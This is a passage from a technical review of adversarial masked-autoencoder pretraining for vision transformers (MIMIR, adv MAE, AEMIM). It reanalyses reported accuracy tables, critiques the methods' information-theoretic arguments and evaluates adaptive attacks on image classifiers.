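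Xu and colleagues report the accuracies behind such gains in an ablation. They pretrained ViT-T, a narrower relative of ViT-S, on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs, then fine-tuned it adversarially for 50 epochs using ten-step PGD at 8/255. The "adv MAE" rows are for models pretrained on attacked images without the mutual-information penalty that MIMIR adds.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD | Surviving share |
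|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 69.02 | 42.31 | 61.3 |
| adv MAE, one attack step | 74.69 | 46.28 | 62.0 |
| adv MAE, ten attack steps | 73.96 | 45.77 | 61.9 |

The ten-step model beats MAE by 3.46 points under PGD and 4.94 points on clean images. These are exactly the CIFAR-10 gains reported for Adv-MAE, so the poster and this row of the ablation almost certainly describe the same models and should not be counted as independent replications.

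The one-step model's lead of 3.97 points over MAE is more than five times the standard error of the difference. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so that standard error would be about 0.7 points even if each model were tested on its own independent sample.

Most of the one-step model's 3.97-point lead over plain MAE under PGD comes from its higher clean accuracy, as was also true when MAE weights beat supervised weights on ImageNet. If the attack had left the same fraction of correct answers intact as it did for plain MAE, the one-step model would have scored 45.79%, which accounts for 3.48 points of the lead. Adversarial pretraining seems to have produced a better classifier overall, and adversarial fine-tuning made about the same fraction of its correct answers robust as it did for plain MAE.

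All three models in this ablation could probably have done better with a higher fine-tuning learning rate. Xu and colleagues used MAE's default of 0.0005, but in a separate test with MIMIR on the same ViT-T, raising the rate to 0.05 increased clean accuracy from 76.30% to 85.12% and PGD accuracy from 47.60% to 50.30%. If robust pretraining mainly speeds up adversarial fine-tuning, as *Adversarial Robustness* found for older tasks, its advantage should be largest when fine-tuning stops early or is slow. Repeating the ablation at the higher rate would show how much of that advantage disappears when fine-tuning is faster.

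### Why ten attack steps were no better than one

Xu and colleagues argue that perturbations help by making reconstruction harder, which forces the encoder to learn more useful features. If so, a stronger attack should help more, but the ten-step model scored 0.51 points lower under PGD than the one-step model.

That gap is too small to show that ten steps are worse. It is 51 test images, which is less than the standard error for independent samples. Even in a paired comparison where the models disagreed on 15% of the images, it would be only 1.3 standard errors. The extra steps still brought no visible gain, and that needs explaining.

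The one-step attack may have been nearly as strong as the ten-step attack. It started from a random point within the budget of 8/255, took a step of 10/255 and clipped the result. If the starting points were uniform, 62.5% of the pixel values ended at the limit of the budget, and the average shift in the chosen direction was 6.9/255, or 86% of the maximum. More steps help only if the gradient changes direction between them. In the one-pixel example it never does, so a single full step finds the worst perturbation. A masked autoencoder's reconstruction error may also be close to linear over such a small range, but the ablation does not report the error after one step and after ten, which would confirm this.

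Another possibility is that the ten-step attack was much stronger, but only at finding perturbations that damage pixel predictions. Robust accuracy depends on perturbations that change the predicted class. Adversarial fine-tuning searches for these directly, and it was identical for all three models.

Making reconstruction too difficult could also hurt. MAE already masks three quarters of the image, and a strong attack corrupts the remaining quarter. The decline from one step to ten is consistent with this but too small to count as evidence for it.

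A useful control would be pretraining with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation. If noise helped as much as the attack, the benefit would come from learning to denoise images in general, and searching for harmful directions would be unnecessary.

In practice, a one-step attack is strongly preferable because it takes less computation. Each attack step adds a pass through the encoder on a quarter of the patches. Over 800 epochs, plain MAE uses the equivalent of 200 full passes per image, compared with 400 for the one-step version and 2,200 for the ten-step version. Xu and colleagues chose the one-step attack for MIMIR on all their datasets.

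### The collapse on ImageNet

In the ImageNet ablation, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S from different starting weights, using the same one-step attack at 4/255. AutoAttack accuracy was 19.32% from adv MAE weights, 31.40% from random weights and 35.64% from plain MAE weights, so adversarial pretraining did 12 points worse than no pretraining. Fine-tuning with two attack steps instead of one raised the adv MAE result to 36.90%.

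The failure looks like catastrophic overfitting, though it was milder than the complete collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded.

Fine-tuning with one additional attack step recovered 17.6 points, which shows that the pretrained weights were usable. Such a recovery would have been unlikely if attacking the reconstruction had ruined the encoder. The score of 19.32 is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the pretrained features and should not be used to represent adversarial pretraining in a comparison of methods.

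Adversarial pretraining might still have made the collapse more likely. Random, supervised and plain MAE weights went through the same kind of one-step fine-tuning without collapsing. This difference may be chance, since catastrophic overfitting can begin abruptly and only one run in the comparison collapsed. But if the ImageNet pretraining also used a single attack step, as Xu and colleagues' default settings suggest, the encoder could have learned to defeat that step by curving its response around each image. One-step fine-tuning would then start from a network on which its attack already worked poorly.

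Two tests that need little compute could separate these explanations. The first is to repeat the one-step fine-tuning with several random seeds, from both MAE and adv MAE weights, to see whether the collapse is more common after adversarial pretraining. The second is to attack the pretrained autoencoder's reconstruction with one step and then with ten. A much larger error under ten steps would suggest that the autoencoder had overfitted before fine-tuning began.

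The 36.90% result is also weak evidence that adversarial pretraining helps on ImageNet. It is 1.26 points above plain MAE's, but the two models were fine-tuned against different attacks. Two-step fine-tuning might have improved plain MAE by as much or more, since the choice of fine-tuning attack made a difference of more than 1.26 points for another of Xu and colleagues' models. The ablation has no two-step result for plain MAE, so it is unclear whether attacking the reconstruction added anything.

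## MIMIR and its mutual-information penalty

MIMIR adds one loss term to an adversarial masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct clean pixels from attacked patches. The term penalizes the encoder for retaining information about the attacked image. Xu and colleagues support the penalty with a theoretical argument and report strong ImageNet results for plain ViTs. But the argument has serious gaps, and in their CIFAR-10 ablation the penalty contributes much less than the attack on the reconstruction does.

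### Mutual information and the loss

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It builds on entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two random quantities X and Y,

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y),$$

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after one learns Y. A roll of a fair eight-sided die has an entropy of 3 bits. Learning whether the number is even leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the roll and its parity share 1 bit.

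The idea for the penalty comes from information bottleneck theory. For an input x with label y, the theory looks for an internal representation t that minimizes

$$I(x;t)-\beta\,I(y;t).$$

Such a representation discards as much of the input as possible while keeping what helps to predict the label, and β sets the balance. MIMIR has no labels during pretraining, so reconstruction takes their place:

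$$L_{\text{MIMIR}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big\|\hat x_i-x_i\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,I(x+\delta;z).$$

The first term is the adversarial autoencoder's error on the hidden patches, z is the encoder's output for the attacked visible patches, and λ is the penalty's weight, set to 0.00001 in the main experiments. Reconstructing the hidden patches requires information about the image but not about the perturbation δ, so if the penalty limits the total information in z, the encoder should keep the image content and drop δ.

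Pretraining lasts 800 epochs, hides 75% of the patches, and uses a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial fine-tuning then lasts 100 epochs. By default, it uses ten-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and a one-step attack at 2/255 or 4/255 on ImageNet.

Pretraining a ViT-S on ImageNet for 800 epochs on four GPUs took 61.2 hours with MIMIR and 59.9 with plain MAE. The small difference is surprising because the attack alone adds a second pass through the network for each batch. The GPUs were probably idle much of the time while images loaded. On CIFAR-10, where loading is easier, MIMIR took 14% longer than MAE.

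### Estimating dependence with HSIC

Nobody can compute the mutual information between an image and its encoding directly, because that would require the probability distribution of images with thousands of pixel values. Xu and colleagues therefore substitute the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence by comparing similarities within a batch. A kernel function turns the distance between two vectors u and v into a similarity between 0 and 1:

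$$\kappa(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a batch of N images, the matrix K_x holds the similarities between all pairs of attacked inputs and K_z those between all pairs of encodings. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_x\,C\,K_z\,C\big),\qquad C=I-\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and C removes the average similarity, so the estimate is high when inputs that are unusually alike also have encodings that are unusually alike. For a batch of two images, with similarity a between the inputs and b between the encodings, the formula reduces to (1 − a)(1 − b)/4. Training has little influence over a, so the penalty mostly pushes b toward 1, making the encodings of different images more alike. The reconstruction error counteracts this, because the decoder can't reconstruct two different images from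 the same encoding.

HSIC can change when mutual information doesn't. If an encoder shrinks all of its encodings to a tenth of their length, the mutual information stays the same, because the shrinking can be undone given the exact value of z. HSIC falls, because with σ fixed the encodings now look more similar. A theorem about mutual information therefore doesn't automatically apply to a network trained with HSIC.

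### How much the penalty contributes

Xu and colleagues tried three weights for the penalty and two ways of estimating it, HSIC and matrix-based Rényi mutual information. The Rényi method computes entropies from the eigenvalues of the same kind of similarity matrices that HSIC uses. They used the same setup as the adv MAE ablation, with ViT-T on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages.

| Weight λ | HSIC, clean | HSIC, PGD | Rényi, clean | Rényi, PGD |
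|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69.63 | 43.17 | 75.00 | 46.11 |
| 0.00001 | 76.30 | 47.60 | 75.53 | 46.75 |
| 0.000001 | 74.90 | 46.19 | 74.60 | 45.66 |

Without the penalty, the model pretrained with a one-step attack reached 46.28% under PGD. The best version of MIMIR beats plain MAE by 5.29 points. The attack on the reconstruction accounts for 3.97 of these points and the penalty for 1.32, about one point of which comes from higher clean accuracy.

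Even 1.32 points may overstate the penalty's benefit. Only two of the six settings beat the unpenalized model under PGD, and the six average 45.91%, slightly below that model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues chose HSIC and λ = 0.00001 because that combination did best in this comparison, and the best of six noisy results tends to look better than it would in a second run.

The size of the penalty is also puzzling. By the published formula, HSIC can't exceed 1, so at the chosen weight it adds at most 0.00001 to the loss. A typical pixel error of a tenth of the range already gives a squared error of 0.01, a thousand times as much. Yet raising λ to 0.001, where the term can add at most 0.001, lowered PGD accuracy by 3.11 points compared with no penalty. A small term can matter if it changes steeply with the model's weights, which depends on σ. Otherwise, the code may scale HSIC differently from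 the formula, or accuracy may vary by several points between runs.

A strong penalty may remove useful information about the image, which would explain the poor result at λ = 0.001, where clean accuracy fell almost to the level of plain MAE. *Learning Mask Invariant Mutual Information for Masked Image Modeling*, a separate information-bottleneck analysis of masked autoencoders, likewise argues that good features must balance relevant and irrelevant information.

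### The Fano bound

The main theoretical argument concerns an arbitrary classifier F trained on clean images. Let a = F(x + δ) be the label F gives the attacked image, and let r = F(x̂) be the label it gives the autoencoder's reconstruction. Xu and colleagues expect the two labels to differ often if the autoencoder is good, because the attack corrupts a, while the reconstruction should resemble the clean image. They try to show that low mutual information goes with a high disagreement rate p, the probability that a ≠ r.

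The derivation begins with the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a quantity can add information about something else. F computes a from x + δ, while r depends only on z through the decoder. The labels therefore can't share more information than the attacked image and its encoding do:

$$I(a;r)\le I(x+\delta;z).$$

By definition, I(a; r) = H(a) − H(a | r). Fano's inequality limits the last term. Someone who knows r and wants to know a can first find out whether the labels agree, which takes at most H_b(p) bits, where

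$$H_b(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If the labels disagree, a is one of the other K − 1 classes, and identifying it takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Together, these steps give

$$H(a)-H_b(p)-p\log_2(K-1)\;\le\;I(x+\delta;z).$$

With ten equally likely classes, H(a) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. At a disagreement rate of 0.5, the left side is 3.32 − 1 − 0.5 × 3.17, or about 0.74 bits, and it falls to zero at a rate of 0.9. If an encoder passes on less than 0.74 bits, the labels must therefore disagree more than half the time.

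No useful encoder operates in that range. For CIFAR-10, the left side never exceeds 3.32 bits, so once the encoding carries more than that about the attacked image, the bound allows any disagreement rate. Telling the 50,000 training images apart takes 15.6 bits, and reconstructing them takes more. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is about 10 bits, which is still far too few to reconstruct an image. Lowering the mutual information from, say, 1,000 bits to 500 would still leave the disagreement rate unconstrained by this inequality.

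Disagreement is also a poor proxy for robustness, because F's label for the reconstruction can differ from its attacked prediction and still be wrong. If the attack makes F classify a cat as a dog, and F classifies the reconstruction as a ship, the labels disagree but both are wrong. An encoder that ignores its input transmits zero bits, and its decoder produces the same reconstruction for every image. With ten equally likely attacked labels, F's label for that reconstruction differs from the attacked label 90% of the time, which is the rate at which the bound reaches zero. If the true classes are also equally frequent, F classifies the reconstruction correctly 10% of the time.

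Frequent disagreement also doesn't require low information. If an attack always moves the label to the next class in a list, and an autoencoder always restores the clean image, the labels never agree, so p = 1 and the defense works perfectly. But r determines a, which is always the next class, so the labels share the full 3.32 bits.

This example also breaks Xu and colleagues' upper bound. They use the Hellman-Raviv inequality in the form 2p ≤ H(a | x̂), but the left side is 2 here and the right side is 0. The inequality concerns the error of the best possible guess of a from x̂, and F isn't designed to guess a. The upper bound also assumes that the mutual information between a single label and the reconstruction is about as large as that between the whole attacked image and its encoding, which can't be close to true for an encoder detailed enough to reconstruct pictures.

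### Two coins

Xu and colleagues add a shorter argument, which assumes that the image and the perturbation are independent. In that case, they write,

$$I(x+\delta;z)=I(x;z)+I(\delta;z).$$

Training for accurate reconstruction keeps I(x; z) high, so a penalty on the left side would have to reduce I(δ; z), the information z contains about the perturbation.

The equation is false even when x and δ are independent. Let each be a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1, and let the encoder output their sum, z = x + δ. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The left side equals this entropy because z = x + δ. Given x, the sum still has two equally likely values, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(x; z) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. By symmetry, I(δ; z) is also 0.5 bits, so the right side is 1 bit.

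A weaker statement survives. For a given mask, the encoder computes z from x + δ alone, so x and δ together reveal no more about z than their sum does. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

$$I(x+\delta;z)=I(x;z)+I(\delta;z\mid x).$$

The last term is the information that z carries about the perturbation for someone who already knows the image. For independent x and δ, it is at least as large as I(δ; z), and therefore

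$$I(\delta;z)\;\le\;I(x+\delta;z)-I(x;z).$$

For the coins, the inequality is 0.5 ≤ 1.5 − 0.5, which is correct. If reconstruction holds I(x; z) steady while the penalty lowers I(x + δ; z), the encoder can carry less information about the perturbation. The intuition behind MIMIR is therefore sound in this idealized case, although the penalty can also fall because the encoder discards information about the image.

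The attack computes real perturbations from the image, so the two aren't independent. The chain-rule equation still holds, but if the image and the mask determined δ completely, the equation's last term would be zero, and the penalty could remove only information about the image. MIMIR's attack starts at a random point, so the image and the mask don't fully determine δ. Experiments would have to show how much this leaves for the penalty to remove, and HSIC doesn't measure that amount in bits.

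Reducing the information about the perturbation also doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because a single bit is enough to switch a prediction from cat to dog.

### Plain ViTs gain on ImageNet

MIMIR works despite its weak theory. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a ViT-B pretrained with MIMIR reached 54.28% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 50.30% for a ViT-B adversarially trained from supervised weights. For ViT-S, the figures were 46.10% and 44.04%. If the test set was the usual 5,000 RobustBench images, MIMIR's lead is 199 images for ViT-B and 103 for ViT-S. These leads are about four and two standard errors, respectively, under the pessimistic assumption that each model was tested on its own independent sample.

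The ViT-B baseline may be weaker than the ViT-S baseline because it was trained for fewer epochs. Its 50.30% is close to Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch result, while the 44.04% for ViT-S matches their 300-epoch result. A shorter schedule would partly explain why MIMIR's lead is larger on ViT-B. Longer training alone can close most of that gap, since the 300-epoch ViT-B that Singh and colleagues cite reached 53.5%.

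MIMIR's advantage nearly disappears on other architectures. For ConvNeXt-T, Swin and models with convolutional stems, the results with and without MIMIR differ by at most about 0.6 points. That is 30 images out of 5,000, too few to establish a difference in either direction.

MIMIR may plausibly teach a plain ViT the preference for nearby pixels that these networks have by design. Liu and colleagues' SimMIM result for Swin-B is consistent with this.

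The masking method could also explain the smaller gain. MAE can drop hidden patches because a ViT accepts a sequence of any length, whereas Swin and ConvNeXt expect a full grid. Xu and colleagues therefore combined MIMIR with Group Window Attention, which adapts masked pretraining to Swin, and with SparK, which adapts it to convolutional networks. If these adaptations are less effective than MAE, the gain would shrink for reasons unrelated to locality. Better-tuned baselines for the convolutional models could also shrink it. Comparing plain MAE, adv MAE and MIMIR on each architecture, with the same fine-tuning, would help separate these explanations.

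### Larger gains over older baselines

Xu and colleagues also compare MIMIR with two sets of models that another group trained for 300 epochs without pretraining. One set used plain one-step adversarial training, which MIMIR also uses for fine-tuning here. The other used AGAT, which saves computation by discarding patches with low attention scores. CaiT is a deeper variant of the ViT, and XXS24 is the smaller of the two versions below and S36 the larger. The figures are percentage accuracies under 100-step PGD, and separate models were trained for each budget.

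| Network | Budget | One-step training | AGAT | MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 2/255 | 49.41 | 48.85 | 54.55 |
| ViT-B | 2/255 | 50.06 | 51.11 | 55.36 |
| CaiT-XXS24 | 2/255 | 54.26 | 54.08 | 53.37 |
| CaiT-S36 | 2/255 | 52.76 | 53.48 | 56.75 |
| ViT-S | 4/255 | 33.82 | 33.40 | 40.63 |
| ViT-B | 4/255 | 33.39 | 34.78 | 40.46 |
| CaiT-XXS24 | 4/255 | 32.09 | 31.39 | 40.22 |
| CaiT-S36 | 4/255 | 32.84 | 33.17 | 39.16 |

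MIMIR outperforms the better baseline by about 6 to 8 points at 4/255, but these baselines are weak. Liu and colleagues' ViT-S, also trained from random weights, had 43.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than MIMIR's ViT-S had here under the weaker PGD attack.

The CaiT-S36 result depended heavily on the fine-tuning settings. With dropout of 0.1 and a layer-wise decay factor of 0.65, the defaults for the other networks, the MIMIR model scored only 35.60% under PGD at 2/255. Xu and colleagues raised this to 56.78% by using more dropout, varying it with depth and letting the early blocks learn faster. They suggest that dropout helps because deep networks overfit easily in adversarial training. Without these changes, the model would have trailed one-step training without pretraining by more than 17 points. The 21-point gain shows how much tuning can affect comparisons between a new method,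 which its inventors can keep tuning, and fixed published baselines.

### CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues compare MIMIR with plain MAE on three ordinary ViTs and three ConViTs, whose attention layers start out favoring neighboring patches. Both methods followed the schedule above and used the five million generated images. The table also includes a supervised baseline and shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in percent.

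| Network | Supervised ImageNet weights | MAE | MIMIR | Gain over MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 43.62 | 44.27 | 52.96 | 8.69 |
| ViT-S | 46.37 | 50.49 | 53.18 | 2.69 |
| ViT-B | 49.06 | 52.42 | 54.55 | 2.13 |
| ConViT-T | 29.65 | 41.12 | 45.04 | 3.92 |
| ConViT-S | 30.60 | 51.13 | 52.54 | 1.41 |
| ConViT-B | 34.21 | 54.25 | 55.64 | 1.39 |

The supervised baseline had only 40 epochs of adversarial training, compared with 100 for the other two, and apparently did not use the generated images. It had been trained on ImageNet photographs instead. MIMIR's leads of 5 to 22 points over this baseline therefore combine the effects of pretraining, training length and data.

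The comparison with MAE is much fairer, and MIMIR does better in all six cases. It also makes correct predictions harder to overturn. For ViT-B, clean accuracy rose by only 0.44 points, from 88.86% to 89.30%, which would explain about 0.3 points of the 2.13-point gain under attack. For ViT-S, higher clean accuracy explains a little under half of the gain. But in the ViT-T ablation at a low learning rate, it explains almost all of the benefit of attacking the reconstruction. These results don't separate the effect of the attack from that of the mutual-information penalty, so they support MIMIR as a whole.

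At every size, the ConViT gains less than the ViT. This fits the idea that MIMIR partly substitutes for a built-in preference for nearby patches, although the differences for the two larger sizes are small enough to be noise. The gain for ViT-T, the smallest ViT, looks unusually large. With MIMIR, ViT-T comes within 0.22 points of ViT-S under AutoAttack and beats it under PGD, whereas with plain MAE the two are more than six points apart under AutoAttack. A repeat run would show whether MIMIR helps small models this much.

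Patch size affects robustness on CIFAR-10 more than any of these pretraining choices. MIMIR's ViT-S had 56.63% accuracy under PGD with patches 2 pixels wide (the size used in the table above), 51.08% with 4-pixel patches, and 34.60% with 8-pixel patches. Comparisons with published ViTs are therefore fair only if the patch sizes match.

Xu and colleagues also replaced ordinary adversarial fine-tuning with TRADES and with MART, a method that treats correctly and wrongly classified training images differently. Neither improved AutoAttack accuracy. MART raised ViT-B's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 58.07% to 60.35%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.27%, slightly below the 54.55% from ordinary adversarial training. With MART, ViT-S reached 50.81% under PGD but only 39.92% under AutoAttack. Judged by PGD alone, MART would look like an improvement for ViT-B and a modest setback for ViT-S.

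More adversarial fine-tuning did help. With 800 epochs instead of 100 and patches 4 pixels wide, ViT-B reached 60.26% accuracy under PGD with light augmentation and 62.75% with heavy augmentation. Mo and colleagues had found no such benefit on CIFAR-10, but the generated images probably give the model more to learn from during a longer run.

On Tiny ImageNet, MIMIR mainly improved clean accuracy. Its ViT-B scored 65.06% on clean images and 22.82% under AutoAttack. A convolutional network trained by another group with a similar number of generated images scored 53.62% and 23.40%. The same kind of network reached 31.30% under AutoAttack when its generated images came from a model trained on the larger ImageNet dataset.

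Xu and colleagues attribute MIMIR's clean accuracy to the absence of labels in pretraining. Supervised adversarial training teaches the network to assign labels to attacked images, which can conflict with classifying clean images well. MIMIR's pretraining avoids this conflict because the reconstruction target is always the clean image. This argument applies only to pretraining, since fine-tuning uses attacked images with labels, as in ordinary adversarial training.

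That second stage is indispensable. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model pretrained with MIMIR has almost no accuracy under attack.

### Two adaptive attacks

The conference abstract of Xu, Yu and colleagues claims that MIMIR withstands attackers with full knowledge of the defense. The claim refers to two attacks. PGD-MI adds the mutual-information penalty to the classification loss that the attacker tries to increase:

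$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\,I(x+\delta;z).$$

The feature attack ignores the label and moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its value for the clean image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\big\|_2.$$

Both attacks ran for 100 steps. Xu and colleagues compare them with 20-step PGD, but plain 100-step PGD, which they report in their main results, is the better reference. All figures below are accuracies in percent.

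| Dataset | Network | Clean | Plain PGD | PGD-MI | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-S | 88.11 | 56.34 | 56.31 | 78.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 89.30 | 57.87 | 57.85 | 80.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-S | 63.33 | 26.17 | 26.18 | 57.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-B | 65.06 | 25.03 | 25.05 | 58.90 |
| ImageNet | ViT-S | 74.60 | 54.55 | 54.55 | 72.27 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 75.88 | 55.36 | 55.36 | 73.51 |

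PGD-MI is effectively the same attack as plain PGD. Their results on CIFAR-10 differ by at most three images in 10,000 because Xu and colleagues kept the penalty's weight λ at its pretraining value. By the published formula for HSIC, the extra term can change the attacker's objective by no more than 0.00001, so it hardly affects the direction of any step. An attacker trying to exploit the penalty would at least try much larger weights.

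The feature attack is far weaker than plain PGD, and the CIFAR-10 models keep over 20 points more accuracy under it. It uses the whole perturbation budget to move the features far from their original values, but a large shift doesn't change the label if its direction has no effect on the final layer's output. Surviving this attack is therefore only weak evidence that a defense works. Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack had been highly effective, but against frozen encoders without adversarial training.

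Xu and colleagues give the budget for the adaptive attacks on ImageNet as 4/255, but the test almost certainly used the models and budget of their 2/255 experiment, which makes it easier than stated. For this test, they list 20-step PGD accuracies of 54.56% for ViT-S and 55.41% for ViT-B. Their main results are 40.98% and 41.26% at 4/255, but 54.56% and 55.42% at 2/255. The table therefore uses the 2/255 figures for clean and plain PGD accuracy on ImageNet.

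Xu and colleagues present smooth loss surfaces as further evidence against gradient masking. They drew these surfaces by varying the network's weights, whereas an attacker varies the pixels. A loss can change smoothly with the weights and still have gradients with respect to the image that are useless to an attacker, so the plots don't test for gradient masking.

AutoAttack provides better assurance of robustness. MIMIR acts only during pretraining, so the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no decoder, penalty or randomness at test time, and an adaptive attacker has no special mechanism to get around. AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free attack that would expose many forms of gradient masking. Xu and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so other groups can attack the classifiers and repeat the fine-tuning from the same encoders.

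## AEMIM and adversarial examples used to improve ordinary accuracy

MIMIR uses adversarial perturbations during pretraining to produce classifiers that withstand attack. Other methods with similar names use them mainly to learn better general features, which are judged by accuracy on unaltered images. Qi and Shah say that adversarial pretraining is commonly misunderstood as aiming only to resist attacks. An adversary can also make the pretraining task too hard to solve with simple shortcuts, as a high masking ratio can.

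The word "adversarial" in such a method's name describes the training procedure, in which one component maximizes a loss that another minimizes. It doesn't mean that the finished classifier resists adversarial examples.

### Two reconstruction tasks in one network

*AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a second task to MAE, so that the model reconstructs each image once from its ordinary masked version and once from an attacked version. The idea comes from AdvProp, which trained supervised classifiers on clean and attacked images together. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but AdvProp raised it by using separate normalization layers for the two kinds of image.

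AEMIM's training objective is

$$\min_{\psi,\phi_c,\phi_a}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda\,L\big(F(x^m;\psi,\phi_c),x\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L\big(F(x_a^m;\psi,\phi_a),x\big)\Big].$$

F is the autoencoder, L is MAE's reconstruction error, x_a is the attacked image, and the superscript m denotes masking. Both terms use the clean image as the target and have equal weight (λ = 0.5). Both tasks share the weights ψ, while the adapters φ_c and φ_a are small sets of weights for clean and attacked images, respectively.

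By default, the adapters are the normalization layers, which standardize each patch's vector, then rescale and shift its entries by learned amounts. In a ViT-B encoder, each set of these layers has about 38,000 weights, out of about 87 million in the whole network. Using separate class tokens as adapters gave ViT-S the same ImageNet accuracy, 81.4%. Without adapters, accuracy was 81.2%, still above plain MAE's 80.9%.

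After pretraining, Xiang and colleagues discard the decoder and the adapters for attacked images. They then fine-tune the shared weights, ψ, with the adapters for clean images, φ_c. The shared weights learned from both clean and attacked images, but during pretraining ψ and φ_c were used together only on clean images. This protects clean accuracy but may reduce robustness somewhat.

The attack tries to move the encoder's features away from their values for the clean image:

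$$\max_{\|x_a-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|E(x_a^m;\psi,\phi_a)-E(x^m;\psi,\phi_c)\big\|_2.$$

The attack needs no labels and no decoder. It starts from random noise, because the two images would otherwise be identical, then takes two PGD steps within a budget of 2/255, a quarter of MIMIR's. A faster version, Fast AEMIM, attacks only 25% of the images and takes one step.

### Why the attack avoids the reconstruction loss

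Xiang and colleagues also tried the more obvious attack, which maximizes the reconstruction loss. During pretraining, the error on attacked images fell well below the error on clean ones, even though the attack was meant to make reconstruction harder. They concluded that the model was favoring the added task over the original one.

They believe this happened because the attack targets the original task directly and so regularizes the model too strongly. They did not test this explanation, and it fits the result poorly. If the attacked images had simply been too difficult, the error on them should have been higher than on the clean images.

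A leak of information about the hidden patches seems more likely, although this is also conjecture. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that classifiers trained on one-step attacks could become more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the network can learn to use.

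In a masked autoencoder, the hidden pixels serve as the label. The attack uses them to compute the reconstruction error, then perturbs the visible patches, which the encoder receives. Suppose again that a model predicts a hidden value u by multiplying a visible value v by a positive weight w. To increase the error, the attack lowers v when u is above the prediction and raises it when u is below, so the direction of the change shows whether the prediction is too low or too high. MAE's encoder receives 37,632 visible values from a 224 by 224 image, so the perturbation can contain many such clues. AEMIM's separate adapters might make them easier to exploit, since one set processes only attacked images.

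*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether classifiers use such clues. After catastrophic overfitting, a convolutional network classified 99.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a one-step attack, but only 75.9% without an attack. When perturbations were computed from random labels instead of the correct ones, a network trained with a perturbation budget of 16/255 predicted the random labels for up to 90% of the attacked training images, so it was relying mainly on the perturbation.

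AEMIM's standard attack has two steps, which complicates the analogy because Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks. But in the 2023 experiments, catastrophic overfitting also occurred in multi-step training when there were few steps or the steps were large.

The reversal may occur without a leak. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in classifiers when the attack did not use the true labels. It argues that one-step adversarial training can shape the loss surface so that a small step in the attack's direction lowers the loss. A masked autoencoder could similarly learn to make the attack ineffective without extracting information about the hidden pixels.

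An adapted random-label test could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would compute the perturbation as if the hidden patches came from another photograph, then check whether the reconstruction moved toward that photograph. If it did, the model would be using leaked information. The same leak could then affect MIMIR, which attacks the reconstruction loss in a single step. AEMIM's feature attack can't leak hidden pixels, because it is computed from the visible patches alone.

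With the rejected attack, ViT-S reached 81.1% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 81.4% for the feature attack and 80.9% for plain MAE. The difference between the two attacks is about 150 of the 50,000 validation images, too few to establish which is better without repeated runs.

In a similar experiment, *AdPE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pretrained ViT-B for 400 epochs with a one-step pixel attack on the reconstruction loss. Accuracy fell from 83.51% without the attack to between 82.91% and 83.09%, depending on the attack budget. *AdPE* appears to have trained on attacked images alone, whereas AEMIM gives clean images half the weight in the loss. This difference may explain why AEMIM did not lose accuracy with the same kind of attack.

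### Better accuracy, especially on shifted test sets

Xiang and colleagues pretrained ViT-B on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on unaltered images. They then tested it on ordinary ImageNet images and on four sets that differ from the training images:

- ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.
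- ImageNet-C contains common corruptions.

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives an error score and lower is better. Pretraining time is relative to 300 epochs of MAE.

| Pretraining | Epochs | Time | ImageNet | A | R | Sketch | C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 300 | 1.0 | 82.9 | 30.9 | 48.1 | 34.2 | 52.4 |
| MAE | 800 | 2.7 | 83.3 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 51.9 |
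| MAE | 1,600 | 5.3 | 83.6 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| Fast AEMIM | 800 | 3.5 | 83.6 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 49.6 |
| AEMIM | 300 | 2.3 | 83.4 | 34.5 | 49.6 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| AEMIM | 800 | 6.1 | 83.8 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 36.5 | 49.3 |
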